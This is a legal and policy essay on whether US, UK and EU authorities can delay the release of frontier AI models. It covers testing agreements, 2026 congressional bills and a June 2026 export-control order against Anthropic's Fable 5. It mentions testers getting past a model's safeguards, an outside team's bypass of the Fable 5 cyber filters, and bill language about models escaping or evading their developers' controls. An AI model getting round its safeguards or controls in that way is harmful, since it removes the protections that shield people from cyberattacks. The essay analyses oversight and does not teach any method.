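In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the US Supreme Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it power. English law has a similar, older rule. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), the king's messengers had searched a writer's house and taken his papers on a minister's warrant. The court held them liable because no law authorised the search. British ministers can do many things without a statute, such as hiring scientists and opening a testing institute, because a private person could do them too. But they need a statute to override a company's rights.

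The United States is a partial exception, because its government has sometimes asked a court to stop something dangerous without relying on a particular statute. In 1895 the Supreme Court upheld an order against the leaders of a railway strike that had blocked the mail. In 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and some justices in the majority stressed that Congress had not authorised such an order.

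The government could argue that a model able to attack hospitals is more like a blocked railway than a newspaper article, and in an extreme case that might persuade a judge. But the judge, not the government, would then be stopping the release, and the government would have to prove its case with evidence. The testing agreement would contribute little beyond the test results.

The premise covers only lawful releases. If a release would break an existing statute, the agency that enforces that statute can act whether or not the developer has signed an agreement. Export-control and emergency laws are the most likely to apply.

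### What a contract could add

Officials cannot give themselves new powers by signing a document. The Army's medical memoranda at Fort Knox failed because no official had authority to promise the payment rates in them. Likewise, a memorandum between NIST and a developer stating that the US institute "may prohibit" a release would not make NIST a regulator. NIST could not fine the developer or apply the clause to a competitor.

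A clause letting the government delay a release might still be enforceable as the developer's own promise. NIST has statutory authority to make contracts that further its work, and the US government can sue in a federal district court. It could ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within a day or two. Since money would hardly make up for a dangerous release, the judge might well order the developer to wait. A contract could therefore delay a release, but the developer would have to agree to it first and could refuse to sign the next one. The developer would also have a complete defence if the document disclaimed legal force.

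Regulators often obtain firmer promises because they can impose measures if no promise is made. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a developer under investigation may offer to reduce a risk because the European Commission could otherwise impose its own measures. The Commission can then make the offer binding by a formal decision. The American and British institutes have no power to impose such measures.

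### Published and unpublished promises

The closest thing to a promise to delay a release is the Seoul commitment not to deploy a model whose risks are intolerable. Each company decides for itself whether a model's risks are intolerable, and has no obligation to any government to keep the promise. Executive Order 14409 lets developers offer early access, but under section 3(c), the order gives no authority to make approval compulsory.

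On 3 December, the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for the September accord's four main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor. Frontier developers are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. A developer could meet that deadline and launch a model the next day, before the auditor had looked at anything.

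This premise is the weakest of the four because the American memoranda, the British access agreements and the August framework are all unpublished. One of them could easily contain a modest promise, such as not launching until the company has read the testers' preliminary findings. Testers would have good reason to ask for that, and it would be a small burden for a careful developer.

There is also some evidence that developers wait in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate proposal to require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". This description deserves some weight because the three journalists follow AI policy closely, but they do not identify a clause that obliges anyone to wait. A developer may wait because it fears losing government contracts or angering the president.

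No published agreement appears to let a government delay a release, and the unpublished ones probably don't either. If one of those turned out to include a promise to wait, the government would at most have a contract claim against that developer.

### What the institutes may do by law

NIST's general functions, set out in 15 U.S.C. § 272, include keeping the national standards of measurement, helping industry develop technology, and testing and calibrating instruments. In 15 U.S.C. § 278h-1, which covers AI, Congress told NIST to advance "collaborative frameworks, standards, guidelines" and related methods, and to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Neither section lets NIST demand a model or order a company to hold one back. The Commerce Department has regulatory powers over exports, but a part of the department other than NIST exercises them.

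Putting the US institute on a firmer legal footing would not necessarily let the government delay a release. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would "formally" establish the institute within the Commerce Department, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's testing programme would be voluntary.

A Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, is more explicit. The bill, proposed by Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would have the institute assess AI systems using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information". Its new section could not be read as giving NIST's director additional enforcement authority. Congress could therefore make the institute permanent without giving it authority over launch dates.

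The same bill might even make a serious finding harder to act on. Only the institute and the company could see material that the company provided voluntarily and marked confidential. The institute could share aggregated information with other agencies if it did not identify the source. Test results may not count as the company's material, but a cautious official could hesitate to describe a named model's weakness to another department.

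No Act of Parliament gives the UK institute powers over developers. The technology secretary can ask a company to postpone a launch but would need legislation to require it.

### A warning on day 25

Suppose a developer gives an institute a model on day 1 and plans to release it on day 30. On day 25, the testers report that the model can break into a type of network many hospitals use, and that they got past its safeguards in an afternoon. The developer reads the report and thinks the safeguards are good enough.

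| Document | What the government may do on day 25 | If the developer releases on day 26 |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Ask the developer to wait | No breach if the developer carried out its own red-teaming |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | Appeal to the shared aim of safe testing | No breach of a definite promise |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Give the developer findings to consider | A breach only if the developer itself judged the risk intolerable |
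| American memoranda | Give feedback and suggest improvements | Depends on unpublished terms, but nobody has reported a promise to wait |
| Published British memoranda | Share the findings and ask for a response | No breach |
| Executive order and framework, 2026 | Advise the developer and keep testing while it allows access | No breach of the order; the framework's terms are unpublished |
| White House accord, 2026 | Ask the company to put the findings before its auditor and board committee | No breach of any reported term |

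Officials could still brief the hospitals, ask software makers to repair the flaws, or have a minister telephone the company's chief executive. They might also want to warn the public, but a binding confidentiality clause could prevent them from revealing the testers' findings. The testing agreement would then restrict the government's response more than the developer's launch.

If the developer releases on day 26, its legal position under these documents barely changes, but the early release matters a great deal in practice because the testers lose four days in which they might have persuaded the company or helped it fix the problem. The company can still add safeguards or withdraw the model afterwards, unless it has published the weights.

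If the developer's published safety framework promised to resolve such findings before launch, California's attorney general might seek a penalty under SB 53, but the institute could not use that law to stop the launch.

A contract would delay a release only as far as its terms required. If the developer had promised not to release before day 30, a launch on day 26 would be a breach, but the developer could lawfully release the same model on day 30 without fixing the weakness. To prevent that, the contract would have to require the developer to wait until the weakness was fixed, and say who decides when it has been.

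### The European Union's power to restrict models

Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a public authority can restrict a model without the developer's agreement. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. It can require access to the model, including its source code.

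Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" that a developer restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate", which is a broad condition. It can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Although these are called requests, a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

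Developers' duties under this part of the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers have applied only since 2 August 2026. Article 93 sets no maximum length for a restriction. A developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court, normally within about two months. A challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, but the court can suspend it while it considers the case.

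In the day-25 example, the Commission would probably struggle to act before the launch. Except in urgent cases, a developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission adopts a measure. The Act also does not generally require approval before release, and it isn't clear that the Commission could use Article 93 against a model that has never been on the European market. Even a successful restriction would not stop the developer from releasing the model in the United States.

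### The American bills of 2026

Several proposals in Congress would let the government delay a release, but none had become law by early December. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary posted on LessWrong, describes how Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned the frontier-model part of the Great American AI Act into a separate bill within seven weeks. They introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act.

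Under the July version, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, seriously harmful conduct without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

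The secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, and it would expire after 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to the federal district court in Washington. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

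The U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also allow orders narrower than a complete ban. The secretary could restrict particular users or uses, or permit deployment only with specified safeguards. An order would normally cover versions that anyone produced by further training the same model, so a developer could not escape it by slightly changing the model and renaming it.

In the day-25 example, the secretary could treat a launch five days away as an impending risk and issue a provisional order that day. The order would last until day 70 unless the secretary lifted it earlier or a court set it aside. A launch on day 26 would be illegal, even if the developer thought its safeguards were adequate. The testers' report alone would not stop the release, because the secretary would make the decision.

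The July version would also have made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. To use another law, they would have needed a different ground.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues compare the new version with two other proposals and find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

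The second proposal, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, dates from 3 December. It would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whether or not there was evidence of danger. Independent verification organisations would assess the models. In the day-25 example, the developer could not launch on day 26 or day 30 without approval, even if the testers had found nothing wrong. A licensing system like this does not need an emergency time limit, because the developer must wait for permission.

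The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or released. The models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes a separate emergency power for a "serious and immediate danger". The secretary would get this power almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

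Anthropic circulated a narrower bill in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block only models that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

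The numbers are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would have to show a court that the risk was imminent before it could block a model. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act first, and the developer would have to challenge the order in court. In the day-25 example, a government that had to go to court first might have only five days to prepare its evidence and persuade a judge.

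Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to a different department, Homeland Security. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the department could order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Developers would also have to keep the ability to slow down or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office.

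A bill can require testing without making deployment depend on the result. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises a 2025 Senate bill that would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without taking part in a federal testing programme and handing over any materials requested. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Because the condition for deployment is participation, a developer that had cooperated fully and received a terrible result could still argue that it was free to launch.

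State laws so far do not let a government delay a release either. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These duties may discourage a reckless launch, but they do not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

### Whether the missing power is a defect

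Supporters of voluntary testing have a good practical case. Developers have given the institutes models without safeguards, along with technical details that competitors would want. They might share much less with an office that could cancel a launch. Any conversation could become evidence in a dispute, so a company's lawyers would probably want to attend. Testers would also lose the informal help that makes a short test useful, such as an engineer mentioning where the model had recently behaved strangely.

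American aviation provides some support for this argument. In the 1970s the Federal Aviation Administration set up a system for pilots to report mistakes and near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 and removes identifying details before sharing them. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot's report helps other people avoid accidents, while a test before release concerns one product about to go on sale.

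Another advantage is that an institute can change its tests as soon as a new danger appears, without writing a regulation or giving a company a hearing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent checks on AI, supports the FRONTIER Act but warns against writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place", in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. He favours competition among independent verifiers. But he is arguing against rigid safety standards, and an emergency power can be flexible about the danger it covers.

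How well a power to delay releases worked would also depend on the people using it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a proposed testing gate would bind "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI, the US institute, is small and has had several recent changes of leadership, so it might hold up harmless models for lack of staff or approve dangerous ones after a superficial test. It is also close to the White House, so there is a risk that a president could use delays to punish a company he disliked. Time limits and court review would reduce that risk, but even a 45-day delay could badly hurt a company in this industry.

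The argument for a power to delay is that voluntary testing fails when it matters most. A careful developer will usually act on a serious warning without being forced to, but one that is short of money, behind its rivals or convinced that the testers are wrong can ignore it. Jacobs said the aim of her bill was that safety should never depend "on a company's promise". Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, similarly argues that legislation is needed to require every company to have independent monitors.

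Voluntary delay also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause alone. A company that wants to be careful may be better able to wait if the law requires its competitors to wait too.

On balance, the lack of a power to delay releases looks like a defect in the system as a whole, but not necessarily in the testing institutes. The case for candour is a reason to keep the final decision away from the testers, but a much weaker reason to let nobody make it. American air-crash investigators, for instance, cannot ground an airliner, but the aviation regulator can, and it can act on their findings. The FRONTIER Act would divide the work similarly, with outside verifiers assessing the largest developers and the commerce secretary deciding whether to issue an order.

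That division would lose some of the benefits of voluntary testing. Developers would know that a bad result might reach the secretary within days, and some would probably become less open. Whether that loss is acceptable depends partly on how often developers now reject serious warnings, and outsiders can't count those cases while the agreements and most of the findings stay secret. The case for an emergency power is stronger for models with open weights, because a government can't recall the weights if it waits until after release to see whether the testers were right.

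## How the US government restricted new models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government kept two developers from offering new models to most of their customers. It issued an order to Anthropic under export-control law and made a request to OpenAI. Nobody has reported that officials relied on a testing agreement in either case.

### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different protections. Fable 5, the public version, had filters meant to block help with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute, private testers and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive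 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company said the government had also approved the deployment (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its filters. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It later found that several older and weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same flaws.

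At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it "until further notice" to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The company faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed (News Times (2026), reprinting Bloomberg). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, but not US citizens or permanent residents.

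Lutnick had restricted only foreign access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Americans lost access to models they could still lawfully use. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, and other developers may now be building such checks for that reason.

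### How export law reaches access to a model

Lutnick's letter was an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send one privately, without first publishing a rule, and it takes effect immediately. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) said the tool was not new but called the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

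Lutnick cited two powers. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Reuters' expert source thought Commerce had never used the first power.

Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This is how the letter could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff. It is much less clear that a customer who types a question into Fable 5 has received an export.

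Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be controlling. The model's weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but they stay on the developer's servers, so controlling them would affect some employees and hardly any customers. The model's answers might also count as controlled technology, since the rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and a working attack program could be such information. Access to the running model fits the law least well, but the letter restricted all such access.

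The main objection concerns the scope of the statute. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that export controls did not cover remote use of cloud software if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the three opinions were still on the agency's website when Lutnick sent the letter. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. In addition, the military-intelligence regulation concerns named countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied equally to a customer in Canada.

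The government has some arguments for using export controls. They have long covered software and knowledge as well as goods, and Loveless (2026) argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that a model that can find unknown security flaws is the kind of dual-use technology they exist for. Officials could add that access can amount to a transfer, because a foreign laboratory can put millions of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this.

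Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is sceptical of the distillation argument. BIS stated in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chatbot conversation a deemed export if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make object code one.

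On this point the objectors have the stronger argument, at least against a ban on all foreign access. Neither the old opinions nor the bill settles this, since an agency can change its interpretation and Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers that already exist. But to defend the ban in court, Commerce would have had to argue that any foreigner using Fable 5 was receiving controlled technology, even one asking for a recipe. A narrower order against specific cyber outputs would have been easier to defend, but harder for Anthropic to apply if its filters were as weak as officials believed.

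Another objection is procedural. Section 4817 helps the government by expressly mentioning informing a person that a licence is required, but it applies to technologies that agencies have identified through joint review and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and whether anyone had compared Fable 5 with other models by the same standard.

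At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that is-informed letters did not require one (S&P Global (2026)). That reasonably describes how BIS uses its military-intelligence regulation, but it doesn't answer the members' question about section 4817, which has its own procedure. The restrictions would still have been hard to contest, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act.

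Free speech is the least developed of the objections. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and argued, among other things, that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which the president may not restrict under his emergency sanctions powers. Lutnick, however, had relied on a different statute, which has no such exemption. The export rules exempt published software, but Anthropic had never published the model's weights. The First Amendment still limits every statute. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech but that the government may sometimes regulate it because of what it does. A court might well treat a model's answers the same way.

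No judge ruled on the restrictions. Legion dropped its case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Commerce can therefore use the same legal theory again, and the next developer will have no precedent to rely on.

### The end of the controls and what Anthropic undertook

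Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off.

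By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that researchers at the US institute had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's account of the institute's opinion, but it is awkward for the government. When a congresswoman asked Kessler whether BIS had analysed the risk itself, he replied that assessment was the US institute's job. The institute may therefore have supplied the case against the model even though it thought highly of the safeguards that officials found inadequate, perhaps because it assessed what the model could do without them.

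In the same announcement Anthropic made four undertakings:

- to give designated government partners "expanded early access" to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, so that they can run tests before broad release;
- to investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government and share new safeguards for testing;
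- to set up teams for joint research and provide the government with computing power;
- to work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The first undertaking is more definite than anything NIST has announced about the American memoranda. Anthropic wrote that it "will" provide access and mentioned no right to decline in a particular case. But it did not say how many days the testers would get or promise to hold back a model that did badly, and it apparently decides for itself which models "materially advance" the frontier.

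The announcement is a unilateral pledge in a blog post, so on its face it is less binding than a contract and no more binding than a memorandum that disclaims legal force. The best argument for treating it as something more is that Anthropic made promises in exchange for relief from the controls. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick linked the end of the controls to what Anthropic had agreed to do, such as proactively detecting security risks (DW, citing Reuters). The earlier letter recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", which Lutnick did not explain (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

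That argument probably fails. Lutnick was exercising a regulatory power, and nobody has reported a signed agreement or terms definite enough for a court to find a breach. He removed the need for a licence instead of granting one with conditions, which would have made the undertakings enforceable because breaking the conditions of an export licence is an offence. Anthropic still has a stronger reason to keep these promises than it had under its memorandum, because if it broke one, Commerce could send another letter the next day.

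### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch. The company knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect officials to approve each customer. Two White House offices, one responsible for science and technology policy and the other for national cybersecurity, asked the company to limit the release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), it was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model's launch in advance.

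In a memo on 25 June, Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview (The Information). The next day OpenAI opened the three versions of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. It described the approval process more mildly to reporters, as sharing names with the government and receiving feedback, though it also said that customers had to be cleared first (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

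The White House offices do not appear to have cited any legal authority. Executive Order 14409, then three weeks old, gave them none, and officials had not finished designing the voluntary framework it called for. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was limiting the launch "at their request" and that this was the best route to a wider release within weeks. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders.

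During the preview, the US institute tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The limit ended after 13 days, on 9 July, when the company released GPT-5.6 to everyone. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase and said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

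The official was right about the law, since OpenAI could have released the model to everyone on 26 June without breaking any known order. The official's account is less convincing as a description of what happened, because companies do not normally let the government choose their customers if they think the decision is entirely their own.

### Orders, threats and requests

Because the order was made under a statute, Anthropic would have risked prosecution if it had kept Fable 5 open to foreigners after 12 June, even if it thought the order unlawful. It could have challenged the order in court, but would have had to obey in the meantime or accept that risk. A company that turns down a request risks only losing the goodwill of the person who made it.

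Many government requests are hard to refuse because the official who asks can also punish. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that Anthropic could in theory have ignored an earlier White House request about its Mythos model. The government's leverage was the threat of worsening an already poor relationship. The threat in June was much more specific. Anthropic had reportedly refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and it received an export order within three days of the model's launch.

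OpenAI received the government's request about GPT-5.6 less than two weeks after that order. No one has reported that an official threatened the company, and OpenAI may have shared the government's concerns, since it had found large gains in the model's hacking ability. But OpenAI knew what Commerce had done to its closest competitor, so the request is best described as backed by a credible threat, even if no official stated one.

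American law forbids some pressure of this kind, which lawyers call jawboning. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a state commission that had no power to ban books but intimidated distributors into withdrawing them. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it held that a regulator may not coerce companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. Lakier (2026) writes in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* that lower courts have been deeply divided over which informal acts cross the line, and that *Vullo* should end the division.

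OpenAI would have had a difficult case under this rule. It would have had to show that releasing a model is speech, a question the Supreme Court has not decided, and that the request was coercive. The government's best evidence would have been OpenAI's public description of the limits as voluntary and short-term.

### Whether testing is still voluntary

Several law firms expected the June executive order to have more force than its wording suggests. A legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) concluded that taking part "may prove closer to de facto mandatory in practice", because developers that stayed out would risk national-security scrutiny and reputational damage. Ropes & Gray (2026) thought the arrangements could become expectations that developers would have to meet. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argued that the order's rejection of licensing means nothing if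 models without clearance can face severe restrictions after launch.

Kessler, the head of BIS, gave these critics their best evidence. When a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer ignored the June order's process, and that companies now knew this. BIS had just used such a tool, so his reply was close to an open warning.

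Anthropic's case is the strongest evidence against the critics. The company had submitted Fable 5 for testing, and the government restricted it anyway, reportedly because Anthropic refused to withdraw or repair the model after launch. The episode therefore does not show that officials punish developers for declining tests. Meta still had not signed a testing agreement that June, and no export order against it was reported. The government's power is also narrower than Kessler implied, because it covers only foreign access and might not survive a lawsuit.

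Testing is therefore still voluntary in the sense that no law requires it, and a developer whose models are weak at hacking can probably decline without much risk. A company with a leading cyber model could also refuse, but it would have to plan for losing its foreign customers at a few hours' notice, perhaps just before selling shares to the public. For that small group of companies, "close to mandatory" fairly describes the pressure.

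Cooperation also carries a risk, because a developer that hands over a model early gives officials the evidence they might need for an export order. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said in May that it was unclear what the government would do if a test revealed a danger, and whether it would try to block the release (CIO Dive). But early testing also gives the developer a chance to fix the problem before officials decide an order is necessary, and for a careful company that benefit probably outweighs the risk.

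### What the testing agreements contributed

The agreements helped in practice in both cases. Because of Anthropic's arrangements with the US institute, officials had examined Fable 5 before Amazon's report arrived, and the two sides could quickly test a fix. The institute's tests of GPT-5.6 gave the White House grounds for dropping its limits. Without these working relationships, both restrictions might have lasted longer.

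The testing agreements seem to have had no legal role. Lutnick relied on export law, and the White House offices relied on OpenAI's willingness to agree. No one has reported that either developer used its memorandum as a defence. If the government did approve Fable 5 before launch, as the person close to Anthropic claimed, that approval did not protect the company three days later. A developer that passes a voluntary test gets no legal right to keep its model on sale, because the testers have no authority to grant one.

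### Other powers the government might use

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is often mentioned as another way to control a release. Lydia Clougherty Jones, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CIO Dive that nothing in the June order prevents its use. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to invoke the act against Anthropic, but he wanted to obtain the company's technology for the military on his own terms, not to keep it off the market.

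The act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', require a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials and services as the president considers necessary for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the first power as well established, but the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. A separate part of the act, which was the basis for President Biden's reporting requirement, lets the government gather information from industry but gives it no control over a model's launch.

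Officials who wanted to delay a release would have to stretch the allocation power. They might argue that reserving a model for the government and selected companies allocates a service. But Congress wrote the act to get scarce goods to the military, and it let the president control the general distribution of materials in the civilian market only if he finds them scarce and critical. It is hard to call a model scarce when its developer can offer it to millions of people. Courts have also become suspicious of agencies that find vast new powers in old statutes. As of February, the act's latest extension ran only until September 2026.

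The president's emergency powers over foreign transactions, the legal basis for most American sanctions, fit remote access somewhat better, because the Treasury already uses them to restrict certain cloud services to Russia. But they require a declared emergency and a foreign interest in the transaction, so they could not stop a developer from selling to Americans. They also exempt informational materials, and Legion tried to use that exemption.

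Rozenshtein warns that the government may not need to win such arguments in court, because a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behaviour. Whether a threat works depends on the company. Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms in February despite the threat, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. The designation cost the company military business but left it free to release Fable 5 in June.
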